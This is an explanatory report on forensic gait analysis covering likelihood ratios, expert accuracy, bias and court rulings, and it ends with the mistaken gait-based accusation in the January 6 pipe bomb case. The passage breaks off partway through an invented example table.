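Experts need data on how common each feature of gait is. Birch, Gwinnett and Walker (2016) began a British database of these features in *Aiding the interpretation of forensic gait analysis*. One experienced analyst watched passers-by in shopping centres and busy streets at seven locations. After finishing each record, the analyst chose the fifth person to enter the area. The database covers 1,007 people, with 28 pieces of information about each, including estimates of age and sex.

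Experts cannot simply multiply the frequencies of separate features, because some features tend to occur together. In 71 of the 1,007 people (1 in 14), the right knee pointed inward as the leg swung forward. In 60 people (1 in 17), the right foot pointed inward while it was on the ground. If these features were independent, about 1 person in 238 would have both. But 37 people (1 in 27) had both, presumably because a leg that turns inward at the hip turns both the knee and the foot. An expert who multiplied these two frequencies would make the evidence look almost nine times as strong as it is.

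An expert can avoid this error by counting the people in the database who have the whole combination, but the count soon reaches zero. A combination that occurs in 0.3% of the population would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing among the 1,007 people in the database. A count of zero therefore doesn't show that the combination is unique, and the database can't safely support a likelihood ratio much above 330.

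The limit is far lower for narrower reference populations. The sample included only 36 women over 51, the oldest age group. A combination that 8% of such women have could be missing from the sample, so the highest safe ratio for a suspect in that group is about 12. The observer also left out people who walked with a stick or carried bags likely to affect their gait, although a culprit might do either.

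An Australian database has similar limits. In *Forensic Interpretation Framework for Body and Gait Analysis*, Seckiner, Mallett and colleagues filmed 268 adults walking indoors in identical shoes. Bent fingers were so common (83% of people) that a match on them would have a ratio of at most 1.2. Moderate knock knees were rare (2.2%), so a match on them could have a ratio of up to 45, but that frequency is based on only about six people.

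They plan to estimate the top of the fraction from how consistently one observer scores the same features. To test this, the observer scored ten people from the database repeatedly. This leaves out how a person's walk changes from day to day, so it could make the likelihood ratio too high. *Forensic Gait Analysis* (Seckiner, Roux and colleagues, 2020), a related project summary, also describes checking how features vary and depend on each other by age, sex and ethnicity. An expert needs this information to choose a reference population.

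Few experts calculate a likelihood ratio. In the survey by van Mastrigt and colleagues at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, British and Danish analysts judged the strength of their evidence from experience. Dutch analysts used software to calculate likelihood ratios from a random sample of more than 100 people.

### How accurate are human experts?

People are worse at recognising a walk than they tend to think. In experiments that van Mastrigt and colleagues review, people watched films that showed only the positions of their friends' joints. They named the right friend 36% to 38% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six people. If their mistakes were spread evenly among the other five friends, naming a particular friend would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. In another experiment, people did no better than chance at telling strangers apart.

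Experienced analysts who can replay ordinary video do better. In 2013, Birch and other researchers showed seven analysts five sets of footage, each with a target walker and five "suspects" in identical clothing. The analysts had to decide which suspects, if any, were the target, and they were right in 71% of cases. They did significantly worse when the camera angles differed.

A likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which the analysts matched two different people, which this figure does not show. If they were right 71% of the time both for clips of the same person and for clips of different people, a declared match would have a likelihood ratio of 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.4. With five equally likely suspects, such a match would raise the probability that the matched suspect is the person in the footage from 20% to 38%.

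It is also unclear how much experience helps. A later experiment showed the same footage to 11 people with experience in gait analysis and 19 without. The experienced group was right 72% of the time and the others 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The inexperienced people were significantly more confident in their answers. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a real advantage for experts, but it gives a court no good reason to assume a large one.

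The experienced analysts in this experiment were less confident, and there was no clear difference in accuracy, but Castro-Méndez and colleagues state in their 2025 systematic review that these analysts were both more accurate and more confident. They also repeat a claim that experts are 21 percentage points better than untrained people. That claim compares the 71% with a result from an older experiment in which the target was always among the six people shown, so the two percentages come from different tasks.

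Their review covers nine studies, selected from 762 search results. They conclude that trained observers who look for distinctive features are more reliable than analysts who measure joint angles. But they found no good direct comparisons of the methods, and many of the articles came from the same small group of researchers.

Two of the nine studies tested the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, the British checklist. Fourteen analysts used it to describe computer-generated walkers whose features the researchers had programmed. Their descriptions were 75% accurate on average. Average agreement was about 80% when the same analyst scored a walker again and about 73% between different analysts. These results are fairly good, but Seckiner and colleagues point out that the clean animations do not represent the poor images that surveillance cameras usually produce.

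**Joint angles** are hard to measure precisely, although they seem more objective than an expert's impression. Even in a laboratory, measurement errors are about as large as the differences between people, according to van Mastrigt and colleagues' figures. Suppose a knee angle has a standard deviation of 2 degrees within a person and 5 degrees between people, measurement error also has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and all three follow bell curves. Even if the angles in two recordings agreed exactly, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4. With perfect measurement, it would be about 2.7.

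Several angles together can be much more informative. In one laboratory study, three angles seen from the front were enough to match every walk to the right person. But angles are hard to measure from surveillance video. Seckiner and colleagues found errors of up to 34% when their observer repeated angle measurements, so they dropped angles from their analysis.

The Royal Society's 2017 primer for courts identified many of these gaps. Scoffield quotes its main criticisms: analysts had no credible database of how common gait features are, no published error rates, no standard method and no "black-box" studies, which test experts on cases where the researchers know the truth. The primer concludes that it is hard to see how gait evidence could be described as more than "weak support".

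Practitioners objected to the primer. The expert witness in the O'Neill case told the court that the primer was written by people who had no experience of forensic gait analysis and had not consulted anyone working in the field. She also pointed to later improvements, including the Sheffield tool and the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice. These answer the complaint that there was no standard method. But a shared checklist does not show how often analysts match two different people on real surveillance footage, and she accepted that there was still no database of how common gait features are.

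### How a match score becomes a likelihood ratio

Software outputs a match score, and someone has to convert it into a likelihood ratio. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) describes the usual method, which compares how often a score occurs for pairs from the same source and for pairs from different sources. For gait, researchers would first collect many pairs of recordings in conditions like those of the case, such as different days, different clothes and a similar camera.

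Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs of each kind.

| Match score | Pairs showing one person | Pairs showing two people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 200 | 900 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 250 | 80 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.84 | 200 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.85 or above | 350 | 5 | 70 |

In the earlier example, David scored 0.83 against the man outside the shop, so his likelihood ratio is 13. An expert who reported only that David's score was above the threshold of 0.80 would get a ratio of 550 ÷ 20, or about 28. That is too high for David because it includes the stronger matches at 0.85 and above. Ben scored 0.78, which the system declared "no match", but his ratio is 3, so the score is still weak evidence that he was the man.

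The ratio also depends on who is in the reference population. If the 1,000 pairs of strangers were all of David's age, sex and build, and 60 pairs instead of 15 scored between 0.80 and 0.84, his ratio would fall from 13 to about 3.

In practice, researchers often fit a smooth curve instead of sorting scores into bands. A common method, logistic regression, finds the numbers *a* and *b* that best fit the data in this formula:

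log(likelihood ratio) = *a* + *b* × match score

Specialists call the conversion calibration. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) explains it for speaker recognition, where researchers treat the software's score as the evidence and interpret it using other scores for which they know the right answer. Geradts also limits how high or low the ratios can go, because a few extreme scores are not enough to support an extreme ratio.

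A ratio calculated from a score alone loses some information. Suppose two recordings show the same rare limp, two others show the same ordinary walk, and both pairs score 0.83. The rare limp is stronger evidence, but both pairs get the same ratio. Vergeer argues that modelling the measurements directly would preserve this information, and tested the idea on glass fragments, using measurements of 18 chemical elements. The new method greatly improved on earlier methods of its kind, but a leading system that adjusts its output afterwards performed 1.5 times better. Gait signatures can contain thousands of numbers, so modelling them directly would probably be even harder.

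A conversion can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Geradts tested eight face recognition systems, mainly on computer-generated faces, using one conversion for everyone. For images resembling surveillance footage, the ratios were about twice what they should have been for the most affected ethnic groups, and too low for Europeans. The relative error differed about fivefold between the most extreme groups. The standard measure of overall performance did not reveal these differences. False matches were also more common among women and among people aged 60 to 74. In tests on real faces, the ethnic differences ran in the same direction, but their size varied between datasets.

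Gait scores could have the same problem, since they partly reflect age, sex and build. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for gait on surveillance video. Van Mastrigt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had built a silhouette-based program that calculates a probability suited to the recording conditions, but found no reports of its use in a criminal case.

### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

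Rank-1 accuracy, the usual benchmark result, cannot replace a likelihood ratio, because it does not measure how often gait samples from two different people reach a given match score. It also applies only when the right person is in the gallery.

Suppose the police run 100 searches with a system that has a rank-1 accuracy of 95%. If the right person is in the gallery for only 10 of those searches, the system will rank that person first in 9 or 10 of them. In the other 90 searches, it will rank an innocent person first. Even if the system works as well as its developers reported, only about one in ten of its top matches will be right.

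The strength of a match depends on how often the system wrongly matches different people, as well as how often it recognises the same person. If a system declares a match for 80% of pairs that show the same person and 1% of pairs that show different people, a declared match has a likelihood ratio of 80. If the false match rate is 10% (as in the invented example in the discussion of sex) for strangers who share the suspect's sex, age and build, the ratio for that suspect is only 8.

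Benchmark tests may also use clearer video than the police have, or compare recordings made on the same day. A percentage is even less useful if nobody explains what it measures. This was true of the 94% figure in the January 6 pipe bomb case, where a gait match led to a false accusation.

### How knowledge of the case can bias a comparison

An expert who knows about the rest of a case may see similarities that another expert would overlook or discount. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe the usual working conditions as highly suggestive, because the analyst receives a few clips of the culprit and the suspect, often with information that has nothing to do with gait. Confirmation bias may then lead the analyst to look for features that support the police's theory. Analysts in the experiments chose from five suspects, but a real case may have only one.

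This kind of bias makes a court count evidence twice. Suppose a witness's identification has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a gait comparison has a ratio of 5. If the two are independent, their combined ratio is 50. If the gait analyst was swayed by what the witness said, the comparison may add almost nothing, leaving the true combined ratio close to 10.

Analysts can reduce the risk by scoring the culprit's footage first and by working separately. In Britain and the Netherlands, two analysts usually score the recordings independently. In Denmark, one analyst scores both recordings and then discusses the result with a colleague, who may be influenced by the first analyst's opinion.

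An analyst's own earlier work can also bias a new analysis. Birch compared the footage in the O'Neill case in 2015. Four years later, he advised that someone should analyse it again with newer methods, but he declined to do so himself because his earlier conclusion might affect his judgement.

People can still bias a comparison made with software, because they choose which clips to compare and which people to include in the gallery. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe a partly automated method in which an operator marks ten joints by hand in every frame. An operator who expects a match could place unclear joints where they make the two walks look more alike.

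### The case for gait as supporting evidence

Defenders of gait evidence argue that critics hold it to the wrong standard. Birch and colleagues accept that forensic gait analysis, as currently practised, cannot identify a person. Its purpose is to show whether a suspect's walk is compatible with the culprit's. All four analysts surveyed by van Mastrigt and colleagues described their results as an indication of identity, not proof. The practitioners' textbook *Forensic Gait Analysis: Principles and Practice* presents the method as an aid to identification or exclusion.

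The mathematics supports this argument. A likelihood ratio of 5 is almost useless when there are 10,000 possible culprits, but with five equally likely suspects it raises the probability for one of them from 20% to 56%. A court that ignored all evidence this weak would sometimes lose useful information, especially when the culprit wore a mask and gloves. Although they consider the scientific basis limited, Van Mastrigt and colleagues also accept gait as supporting evidence of fairly low value, provided analysts have data on how common the features are.

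According to the primer, excluding a suspect should in principle be less demanding than identifying one, but even less research supports it. One clear difference may not be enough to rule someone out. Suppose the man outside the shop limped, but the suspect did not when police filmed him later. If there is a 30% chance that the limp would have healed by then, and 98% of other people have no limp, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.3. The odds that the suspect is the man outside the shop fall by about two-thirds, so he could still be that man.

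The weakness in the defenders' case is that the ratio is usually unknown. An expert who reports "limited support" without calculating the ratio leaves jurors to decide how much that means. If five suspects are equally likely beforehand, jurors who take it to mean a ratio of 20 would put the probability that the defendant is the person in the footage at 83%, while a ratio of 2 would give only 33%. Tests on realistic footage of strangers who resemble each other in age, sex, build and clothing could show which ratio is closer to the truth.

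## How have police and courts used gait evidence?

Courts have mostly treated gait as minor supporting evidence, and a human expert has nearly always made the comparison. Judges in England, Northern Ireland, Denmark and Canada have admitted testimony from such experts, while an Australian judge excluded it. Only a few publicly known cases have involved software. Police also use gait to find suspects, but the public learns less about this because a lead may never reach court.

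Few people analyse gait for police and courts. In a 2018 review, van Mastrigt and colleagues estimated that Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands had no more than 30 gait analysts in total. The four analysts they surveyed handled at most about 50 cases a year between them, and one of the four, Ivan Birch in Britain, handled 30 of those.

### Two Danish bank robberies

*Evidence Evaluation of Gait Biometrics for Forensic Investigation* (Bouchrika, 2017) describes a 2004 case in which Danish police noticed that a bank robber had an unusual walk and asked forensic anthropologists at the University of Copenhagen for help. The police secretly filmed their suspect from the same angle as the bank's camera, and the experts compared the two recordings by eye. In both recordings, the man turned his feet outward, and his left ankle tilted inward when it took his weight. He also held his head forward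 and stood restlessly.

There were differences too. The robber stood with his feet wider apart, leaned forward slightly and raised his shoulders. The experts suspected that these differences came from anxiety about committing the crime. That is plausible, but an analyst who counts every similarity and explains away every difference will almost never exclude anyone. To weigh the differences properly, the experts would have needed to know how often stress changes a person's posture in these ways.

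The court convicted the suspect of robbery and called gait analysis a valuable tool. Bouchrika mentions no other evidence against him, so the account doesn't show how much the comparison contributed to the verdict.

A later robbery involved two masked people in white clothing. One of them walked quickly past a camera with a low frame rate, which left the Copenhagen unit with only a few useful images. Researchers argued that joint angles at particular moments in the gait cycle might still help. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe related work that found walking speed affects the angles least at about 30% and 80% of the way through the cycle, when one foot carries the body and when it swings past the other. Choosing those frames reduces the effect of speed, but the angles are still hard to measure from poor video.

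### R v Otway

English courts had already heard gait evidence. *The tell tale steps*, an article in the Canadian police magazine *Blue Line*, dates the first use to R v Saunders in London in July 2000. The fullest early ruling came 11 years later, in a murder case from Manchester.

In August 2006, a gunman shot Mark Daniels dead in the street and escaped in a blue Honda driven by someone else. The prosecution said the driver was Elroy Otway. About half an hour before the shooting, a camera at a petrol station had filmed the driver of a blue Honda, but not clearly enough to show who he was. The footage included 20 seconds of him walking.

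David Blake, a podiatrist (a specialist in feet and lower limbs), spent about six hours comparing this footage with recordings of Otway at a police station. He found five similarities:

- The head was slightly forward.
- The shoulders were square.
- The arms were bent, and the hands swung towards the middle of the body.
- The spine was unusually straight.
- The feet passed close together.

Blake estimated that about 7% of his patients held their heads in this way. But people who visit a podiatrist may walk differently from the public, so his estimate may not hold for the general population. The judge at the first trial let Blake point out the similarities to the jury but did not let him say how likely it was that the driver was someone else. That jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury convicted Otway in June 2009.

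The other evidence was much stronger. Witnesses had seen Otway with the Honda twice in the previous six weeks. Phone records were consistent with his being near the petrol station at the right time, and they placed his phone near the murder scene less than two minutes before the first emergency call. He stopped using that phone the next morning, left work and never returned. The gait comparison concerned only the man at the petrol station, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the same man was driving when Daniels was shot.

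On appeal, the defence argued that gait analysis was not an established forensic science, that Blake was not qualified to compare two people's walks, and that no statistics supported his opinion. The Court of Appeal rejected all three arguments in *Otway v R* (Pitchford, 2011). The defence had accepted that Blake could identify the features of a walk, and the court saw no difference between that skill and the skill needed to compare two walks.

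The court's reasoning overlooks the fact that an expert can describe two walks perfectly and still not know how many other people share the same features. The ban on giving a probability partly addressed this problem by stopping Blake from putting a number on his conclusion, but it didn't help jurors decide how much weight to give the five similarities.

The defence also offered evidence from Allan Jamieson, a biologist and geneticist who argued that a forensic method needs independent testing before a court hears it. The court declined to admit his statement, noting that he was not a podiatrist and that English law does not require a database before an expert can give an opinion based on experience.

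Pitchford limited such evidence by requiring experts to be able to show the court the features behind their opinions, so that jurors need not take the comparison on trust. The court also said it was not endorsing podiatric evidence in general and that judges should consider each application on its merits.

A witness in England does not always need expertise in gait to use it in identifying a defendant. LCCSA's *R v PRIYANKRAI SAVALIA* (2011), a solicitors' association's summary of another appeal, reports the Court of Appeal's ruling that a witness who has spent a long time studying footage of a crime may identify a defendant from a combination of features, including build and gait.

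### R v Aitken and its critics

Canada's first gait case was R v Aitken, a murder trial in British Columbia in which the court admitted a podiatrist's gait comparison in a 2008 ruling. Canadian courts admit expert opinion only if it is relevant, it is necessary to help the judge or jury, no other rule excludes it, and the expert is properly qualified. *Expert evidence in the context of novel science* (2012) quotes this test from the appeal judgment.

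The jury convicted Daniel Aitken of first-degree murder, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in 2012. In March 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada refused him permission to appeal further (*Daniel Christopher Miles Aitken v. Her Majesty the Queen*, 2013). The refusal left the earlier ruling in place but did not decide whether gait analysis is reliable.

The best-known criticism of the Aitken case is *Gaitkeeping in Canada*, by the legal scholars Emma Cunliffe and Gary Edmond. They warn that incriminating expert testimony is a leading cause of wrongful convictions. They argue that before courts admit any method of forensic comparison, researchers should test whether it works and whether the experts who use it are proficient. They welcome Canadian judges' growing attention to reliability, but criticise how the courts assessed it in Aitken.

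Their argument is about whether cross-examination can replace testing. A lawyer can get an expert to admit that gait is not unique, that the footage is poor or that no database exists, but questioning cannot establish an error rate that nobody has measured.

Van Mastrigt and colleagues partly disagree with Cunliffe and Edmond. They object that the criticism rests on only two criminal cases and a selection of the research, and add that the analysts they surveyed knew the limits of their method. But they agree that courts need to know how reliable the method and the expert are. A survey of four analysts can't show how experts in general behave in court, and an analyst who knows the method's limits may still be wrong about a match.

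### Later rulings in Australia and Northern Ireland

In R v Crupi in 2020, an Australian judge, Beale, excluded gait evidence from a witness who had called two walks "remarkably similar". Beale worried that jurors would give this more weight than it deserved, but thought warnings to the jury could deal with that danger. According to Scoffield, who discussed the case in his ruling on Raymond O'Neill, Beale excluded the evidence mainly because he did not accept the witness as an expert. The case therefore gives critics of the whole method less support than its result suggests.

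The O'Neill case began with the murder of Jennifer Dornan, who was stabbed at her home near Belfast in August 2015. A neighbour's camera filmed a man outside the house with a coat pulled over his head. An expert compared the man's walk with O'Neill's by eye. She reported "limited support", the lowest level of support on her scale, for the view that they were the same man.

The defence argued that such a weak finding was irrelevant. In 2019, a different judge had said that an earlier gait report, which also gave "limited support", showed only that the police could not exclude O'Neill. Scoffield nevertheless admitted the new report in March 2022. He reasoned that limited support was still some support and that its modest strength made it less likely to prejudice the jury. He warned the jurors about the limits of gait analysis before the expert testified and again at the end of the trial. He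 also told them they should be able to see the features for themselves.

His point about prejudice holds only if jurors understand "limited" as the expert means it, and without a likelihood ratio they had little basis for doing so.

By the time of the verdict, the jury had much more direct evidence against O'Neill, according to the appeal judgment, *The King v Raymond O'Neill* (Keegan, McCloskey and Fowler, 2025). He knew where Dornan lived and had left a friend's home shortly before the man entered her house. He owned a coat like the one on camera, and the police never found it. Witnesses noticed blood on his clothes. A week after the gait ruling, his nephew's former partner came forward to say she had heard O'Neill admit to killing someone. The jury convicted him of murder in April 2022.

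In December 2025, the Court of Appeal found that his challenge to the gait evidence was not arguable. But by then his lawyers were contesting only the evidence's relevance and fairness, so the appeal did not test whether gait analysis is scientifically sound.

Scoffield had considered that question at trial. He gave three main reasons for accepting the discipline: British courts had admitted it many times, the expert had defended her method under questioning, and practitioners had improved their methods since the Royal Society published its critical primer in 2017. The first reason is the weakest. In Otway, one of those precedents, the court had relied on a podiatrist's account of his own field because no other podiatrist contradicted it. Each new admission makes the method look better established, even if nobody has tested it further.

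The defence may also struggle to find an expert to challenge the method, because gait analysts are scarce and have little reason to testify that their own field is unreliable. Both courts nevertheless counted the lack of a suitable expert against the defendant. Scoffield suggested that an expert in scientific method could have challenged the evidence instead. Jamieson was much that kind of expert, but the court in Otway rejected him partly because he was not a podiatrist.

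Freckelton's *Guarding the Gait* reviews decisions from Canada, Britain and Australia and describes gait analysis as a forensic discipline in its infancy. Scoffield also called the discipline relatively young, but considered it organised and recognised enough for a jury to hear gait evidence.

### What professional standards require

"Gait analyst" is not a protected title in Britain, so people with very different training can offer their services. The Forensic Science Regulator has had a code of practice for their work since December 2019. The second issue, from September 2020, requires experts in England and Wales to follow the code and to declare in their reports whether they did.

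Before starting a case, experts must tell the police or lawyers who hired them that the method relies mainly on observation and can't pick one person out of the general population. They must analyse the unknown person's footage before the suspect's, and may not look back at their notes on the first footage until they compare the two. They should not, for example, compare walking with running.

The code is also meant to shield analysts from information that could bias them. The analyst should receive only the details needed for each stage, and someone else should check beforehand whether the suspect's footage is good enough to use. A second qualified analyst must review every case. If the reviewer disagrees with the findings, the two discuss them until they agree. This can catch mistakes, but both analysts can still be wrong, and their agreement does not provide an error rate.

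Experts who do not use a database must say in the report that their conclusion is an opinion and does not rest on numerical data. If they do use one, they should expect a court to ask how many people it covers, whether those people suit the case and whether the defence can use it too. (Dutch analysts do calculate likelihood ratios from data, but van Mastrigt and colleagues note that Dutch courts have not always admitted them.)

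The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 requires a statutory code for forensic science in England and Wales. According to the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Science Code of Practice*, the code's second version came into effect on 2 October 2025.

The gait code separates investigative opinions, which correspond roughly to leads, from evaluative opinions, which correspond roughly to proof. An investigative opinion helps the police decide where to look. For example, the analyst might report that the person in the footage has an unusual walk, or that the same person may appear in several clips. In an evaluative opinion, the analyst compares that person with a known suspect and states how strongly the comparison supports a match.

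A lead can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided the police check it against other evidence. If a gait comparison reduces 200 possible suspects to 20 and the right person is among them, it saves the police a lot of work, even though it is wrong about the other 19. In court, the same result would be weak evidence against any one of the 20. Much gait comparison work never leads to court testimony. The expert in O'Neill, for example, had prepared about 45 reports for criminal proceedings but had testified only once before.

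### Partly automated systems in Britain and Japan

Researchers at the University of Southampton developed a method that measures the distance between two walkers' postures, and they used it in a London case in 2008. Bouchrika, who worked on the method, describes two bag snatchings on consecutive days in April by robbers who wore helmets and rode a scooter. Police first traced suspects through other evidence, including a helmet found near the scene, and then sent the researchers footage of the robberies and a video of one suspect in custody.

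The method uses the positions of the hips, knees and ankles in each frame, marked by hand or found by software. It measures each position from the left ankle and divides by the walker's height in the picture. If a man is 200 pixels tall and his right knee is 10 pixels to the right of his left ankle and 50 pixels above it, the knee's position becomes (0.05, 0.25). Like the rescaling of silhouettes, this removes the effect of distance from the camera but keeps the walker's proportions, so the result depends partly on build.

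The software then compares a run of *W* frames from each video:

distance = (1/*W*) × sum over the *W* frames of ‖*P*₁ − *P*₂‖

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the lists of joint positions in the two videos. The software tries every pair of starting frames and keeps the smallest distance. If that distance is below a threshold, it treats the walkers as the same person.

The software tries every starting point so that it can line up the same part of the gait cycle in both videos, but this also gives strangers more chances to look alike. With 10 possible starting frames in each video, it makes 100 comparisons and keeps only the best. A threshold set using short recordings could therefore cause too many false matches with longer ones.

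The custody video had only two frames a second, or about two for each gait cycle. The researchers still gave the police a statement that the videos showed the same person, although a distance below a threshold can't establish that. Bouchrika says that other evidence agreed with the result, but does not report what happened in court. The later performance test used 101 people from the laboratory dataset CASIA-B, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on footage like this.

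In *Introduction to Biometrics and Gait Biometrics*, Nixon, who led the Southampton research, calls the London case the first use of gait as evidence. That can be true only of computer-based methods, since human experts had testified years earlier. He also lists a 2014 Australian murder case, again without giving the outcome. By 2018 he was handling up to five cases a year. He still presents it as an open question whether deep-learning methods can be used in forensics.

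Osaka University's system, designed for investigators who are not gait specialists, compares silhouettes instead of joints. An operator selects the footage and can mask parts of the silhouette by hand, perhaps where a bag or a poor outline would distort the comparison. The program then calculates a probability suited to the recording conditions. This improves on a fixed threshold, because the same score is weaker evidence when the camera angles or clothes differ. But masking by hand leaves the same room for bias as marking joints by hand.

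By 2018, van Mastrigt and colleagues knew of no criminal case that had used the Osaka system or any fully automated method.

### Police leads in China and India

Police in China appear to have gone further. In November 2018, the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using gait recognition software. Watrix, a Chinese company that sells such software, told the news agency that its system could identify people from up to 50 metres away, even with their faces covered. Neither the claimed range nor the software's use by police shows how often it picks the wrong person or whether a match has ever led to a conviction.

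Police in Nagpur, India, credited gait analysis with an arrest in October 2026. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reports their account. On 16 October, someone attacked an 82-year-old woman with a wooden rod in her home. Police examined footage from more than 80 cameras and arrested a 35-year-old man within four days. They said they had identified him by his walk, with help from "AI tools and technical data". The newspaper does not report a conviction.

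The police did not name any software, say whether a program or an officer compared the walks, or explain what the technical data were. If the data included phone records, for instance, these may have helped more than his walk to identify him. Police said he often changed his clothes to avoid recognition, which would make a comparison of silhouettes less reliable.

The number of cameras is a poor measure of how strong the match is. Police may have used most of them to follow one person through the city, which requires recognising the same person again in each new clip. If they had to do this 20 times and were right 98% of the time, independently in each clip, the chance that they followed the right person all the way would be 67%. They would still have to find out who that person was.

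A lead like this can point to an innocent person, as a gait match did in the January 6 pipe bomb case. If the Nagpur police found the accused man through his walk, a prosecutor could not present the same resemblance at trial as independent confirmation. The prosecutor would need other evidence, such as fingerprints on the rod or a witness who saw his face.

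## How did a gait match accuse the wrong person in the January 6 pipe bomb case?

In November 2025, an American news site accused a former police officer of planting two pipe bombs in Washington, mainly because software had rated her walk a 94% match with the bomber's. She had a video alibi, the FBI found nothing to connect her with the bombs, and the site retracted its story after agents arrested someone else. The 94% score was not the probability that she was the bomber, and nobody published how often strangers score that high. A reporter also seems to have picked her out because of her walk before the software compared it with the bomber's.

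### From the accusation to the retraction

On the evening of 5 January 2021, the night before rioters stormed the US Capitol, someone in a hood and mask left pipe bombs near the headquarters of the Democratic and Republican parties. Neither exploded. The FBI had still not named a suspect on 8 November 2025, when the conservative site Blaze News published *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025). The officer had been on duty at the Capitol during the riot and later took a security job at the CIA.

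Other news organisations soon found contrary evidence. CBS News reported that a video showed the officer at home with her puppies while the bomber was out, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*. Blaze News added the CBS report to its story but left the accusation online.

On 4 December, the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr., a 30-year-old Virginia man. Blaze News then retracted the story. Law&Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell is posting through* reprints the retraction, which gives the arrest as the reason and mentions no fault in the gait comparison. The retraction adds that the site's sources "continue to stand by the information they provided".

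### The FBI search and the lawsuit

The officer sued for defamation on 21 April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze over suggestion she planted Jan. 6 pipe* (2026) lists the defendants as Blaze Media, the reporters Steve Baker and Joseph Hanneman, and a new media company, Veritas Regnat.

The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* summarises her account of the FBI's investigation. She alleges two agents questioned her at work on 6 November, two days before the story appeared, about "online chatter" that she was the bomber. The CIA put her on leave. The agents asked to look for the bomber's shoes at her home, but a convoy arrived with a bomb-disposal truck, sniffer dogs and armed agents, and a helicopter flew overhead. The search lasted hours, and she then took a lie-detector test that ended early the next morning. She says she returned to work a few weeks later, after showing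 prosecutors the video of herself at home. The FBI declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Blaze Media's lawyer, Michael Grygiel, called the lawsuit "meritless" and said the law protects news reporting on a matter of public concern. He also cited a claim by Cole's lawyers that the officer was under FBI surveillance and had failed the polygraph before the story appeared. Blaze News' own report on the lawsuit (2026) notes that her complaint does not mention the polygraph's result. Cole's lawyers are not a neutral source for that result, because they want to blame her for the bombing.

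The officer accuses the defendants of prompting the FBI's investigation of her and then citing it as independent support. Grygiel's dates might suggest that the FBI had its own reasons to suspect the officer, but she alleges that Baker had already taken his theory to staff of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and he began hinting at it on a podcast on 5 November. Federal prosecutors have since written that the FBI investigated her only because of the Blaze story, in a filing described in Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026). If so, the FBI's interest in her added no evidence beyond the gait match.

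The lawsuit went to Judge Rossie Alston in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. No judgment or settlement seems to have been reported.

### The criminal case against Cole

The main evidence investigators gave for arresting Cole did not include his walk. WTOP's *How investigators connected the dots to DC pipe bomb suspect* describes their sworn statement, in which they said he had bought nearly every major component of the bombs and his phone had connected to towers along the bomber's route between 7:39 and 8:24 p.m. A number-plate reader had also recorded his car about half a mile away at 7:10 p.m. His height, 5 feet 6 inches, was within the FBI's estimate for the bomber of 5 feet 7 inches, give or take an inch.

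Prosecutors also have a video-recorded confession. On 29 September 2026, Cole's lawyers asked the judge to throw it out, arguing that agents used coercive tactics on an autistic man and delayed taking him to a judge so that they could keep questioning him (Raw Story, *FBI kept alleged DC pipe bomber from judge until mental break led*, 2026). In November, Barlow's *Parents of accused Jan. 6 pipe bomber speak out after government claims* (2026) reported the government's claim that he had also confessed to his parents on a recorded line.

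Cole has pleaded not guilty. He faces four charges, and his trial will start in February 2027. The Associated Press' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026) reports that the judge also rejected his claim that President Trump's pardons for the rioters cover him.

The case for the officer's innocence does not depend on Cole's guilt. Prosecutors say she was at home with her boyfriend when the bomber was out, and that the FBI found "zero evidence" connecting her with the bombs. Cole's lawyers still want to argue that she planted them. According to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigated former Capitol Police officer in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*, they asked for subpoenas for the officer, her boyfriend and a podiatrist whom they connect with the gait evidence. Prosecutors called the subpoenas for the officer a "fishing expedition" and asked the judge to refuse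 them. The gait match could therefore still come up at Cole's trial, even though its publisher has retracted it.

### What Blaze News compared

The footage showed the bomber in an alley near the second bomb at about 8:16 p.m., wearing a grey hooded top, a face mask, gloves and trainers, and carrying a backpack. Blaze News used security video of the officer on duty at the Capitol the next day and footage of her playing football for an Ohio club in 2017. The reporters did not make clear which clips the software analysed and which ones people compared only by eye.

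According to Blaze News, the software measured knee bend, hip extension, speed, step length, cadence and "variance", which the reporters did not define. It rated the match at 94%. The analyst who ran it put the match at 96% to 98%, partly because he could see things that the program sometimes handles poorly.

Blaze News did not name the analyst or the software. It gave no error rate and no scores for anyone else, so readers could not tell whether a score of 94% was unusual. Two more unnamed people "familiar with gait analysis" agreed with the result, but they had already seen the software's analysis, so their opinions were not independent.

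Blaze News said that the FBI had released footage of the bomber with a reduced frame rate, and that its own clip, from a different source, showed much smoother motion. But it did not publish that clip, according to Straight Arrow News, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. The frame rate matters because software uses it to calculate speed and cadence. If a camera records 15 frames a second and the software is set to 16.5, a walker who takes 110 steps a minute will appear to take 121.

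### What the 94% could mean

The figure may describe only how close the measurements were. Suppose a program divides the smaller value by the larger one for each measurement, then averages the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Measurement | Bomber | Stranger | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (steps per minute) | 112 | 106 | 95% |
| Step length | 70 cm | 66 cm | 94% |
| Speed (metres per minute) | 78.4 | 70.0 | 89% |
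| Knee bend | 62° | 60° | 97% |
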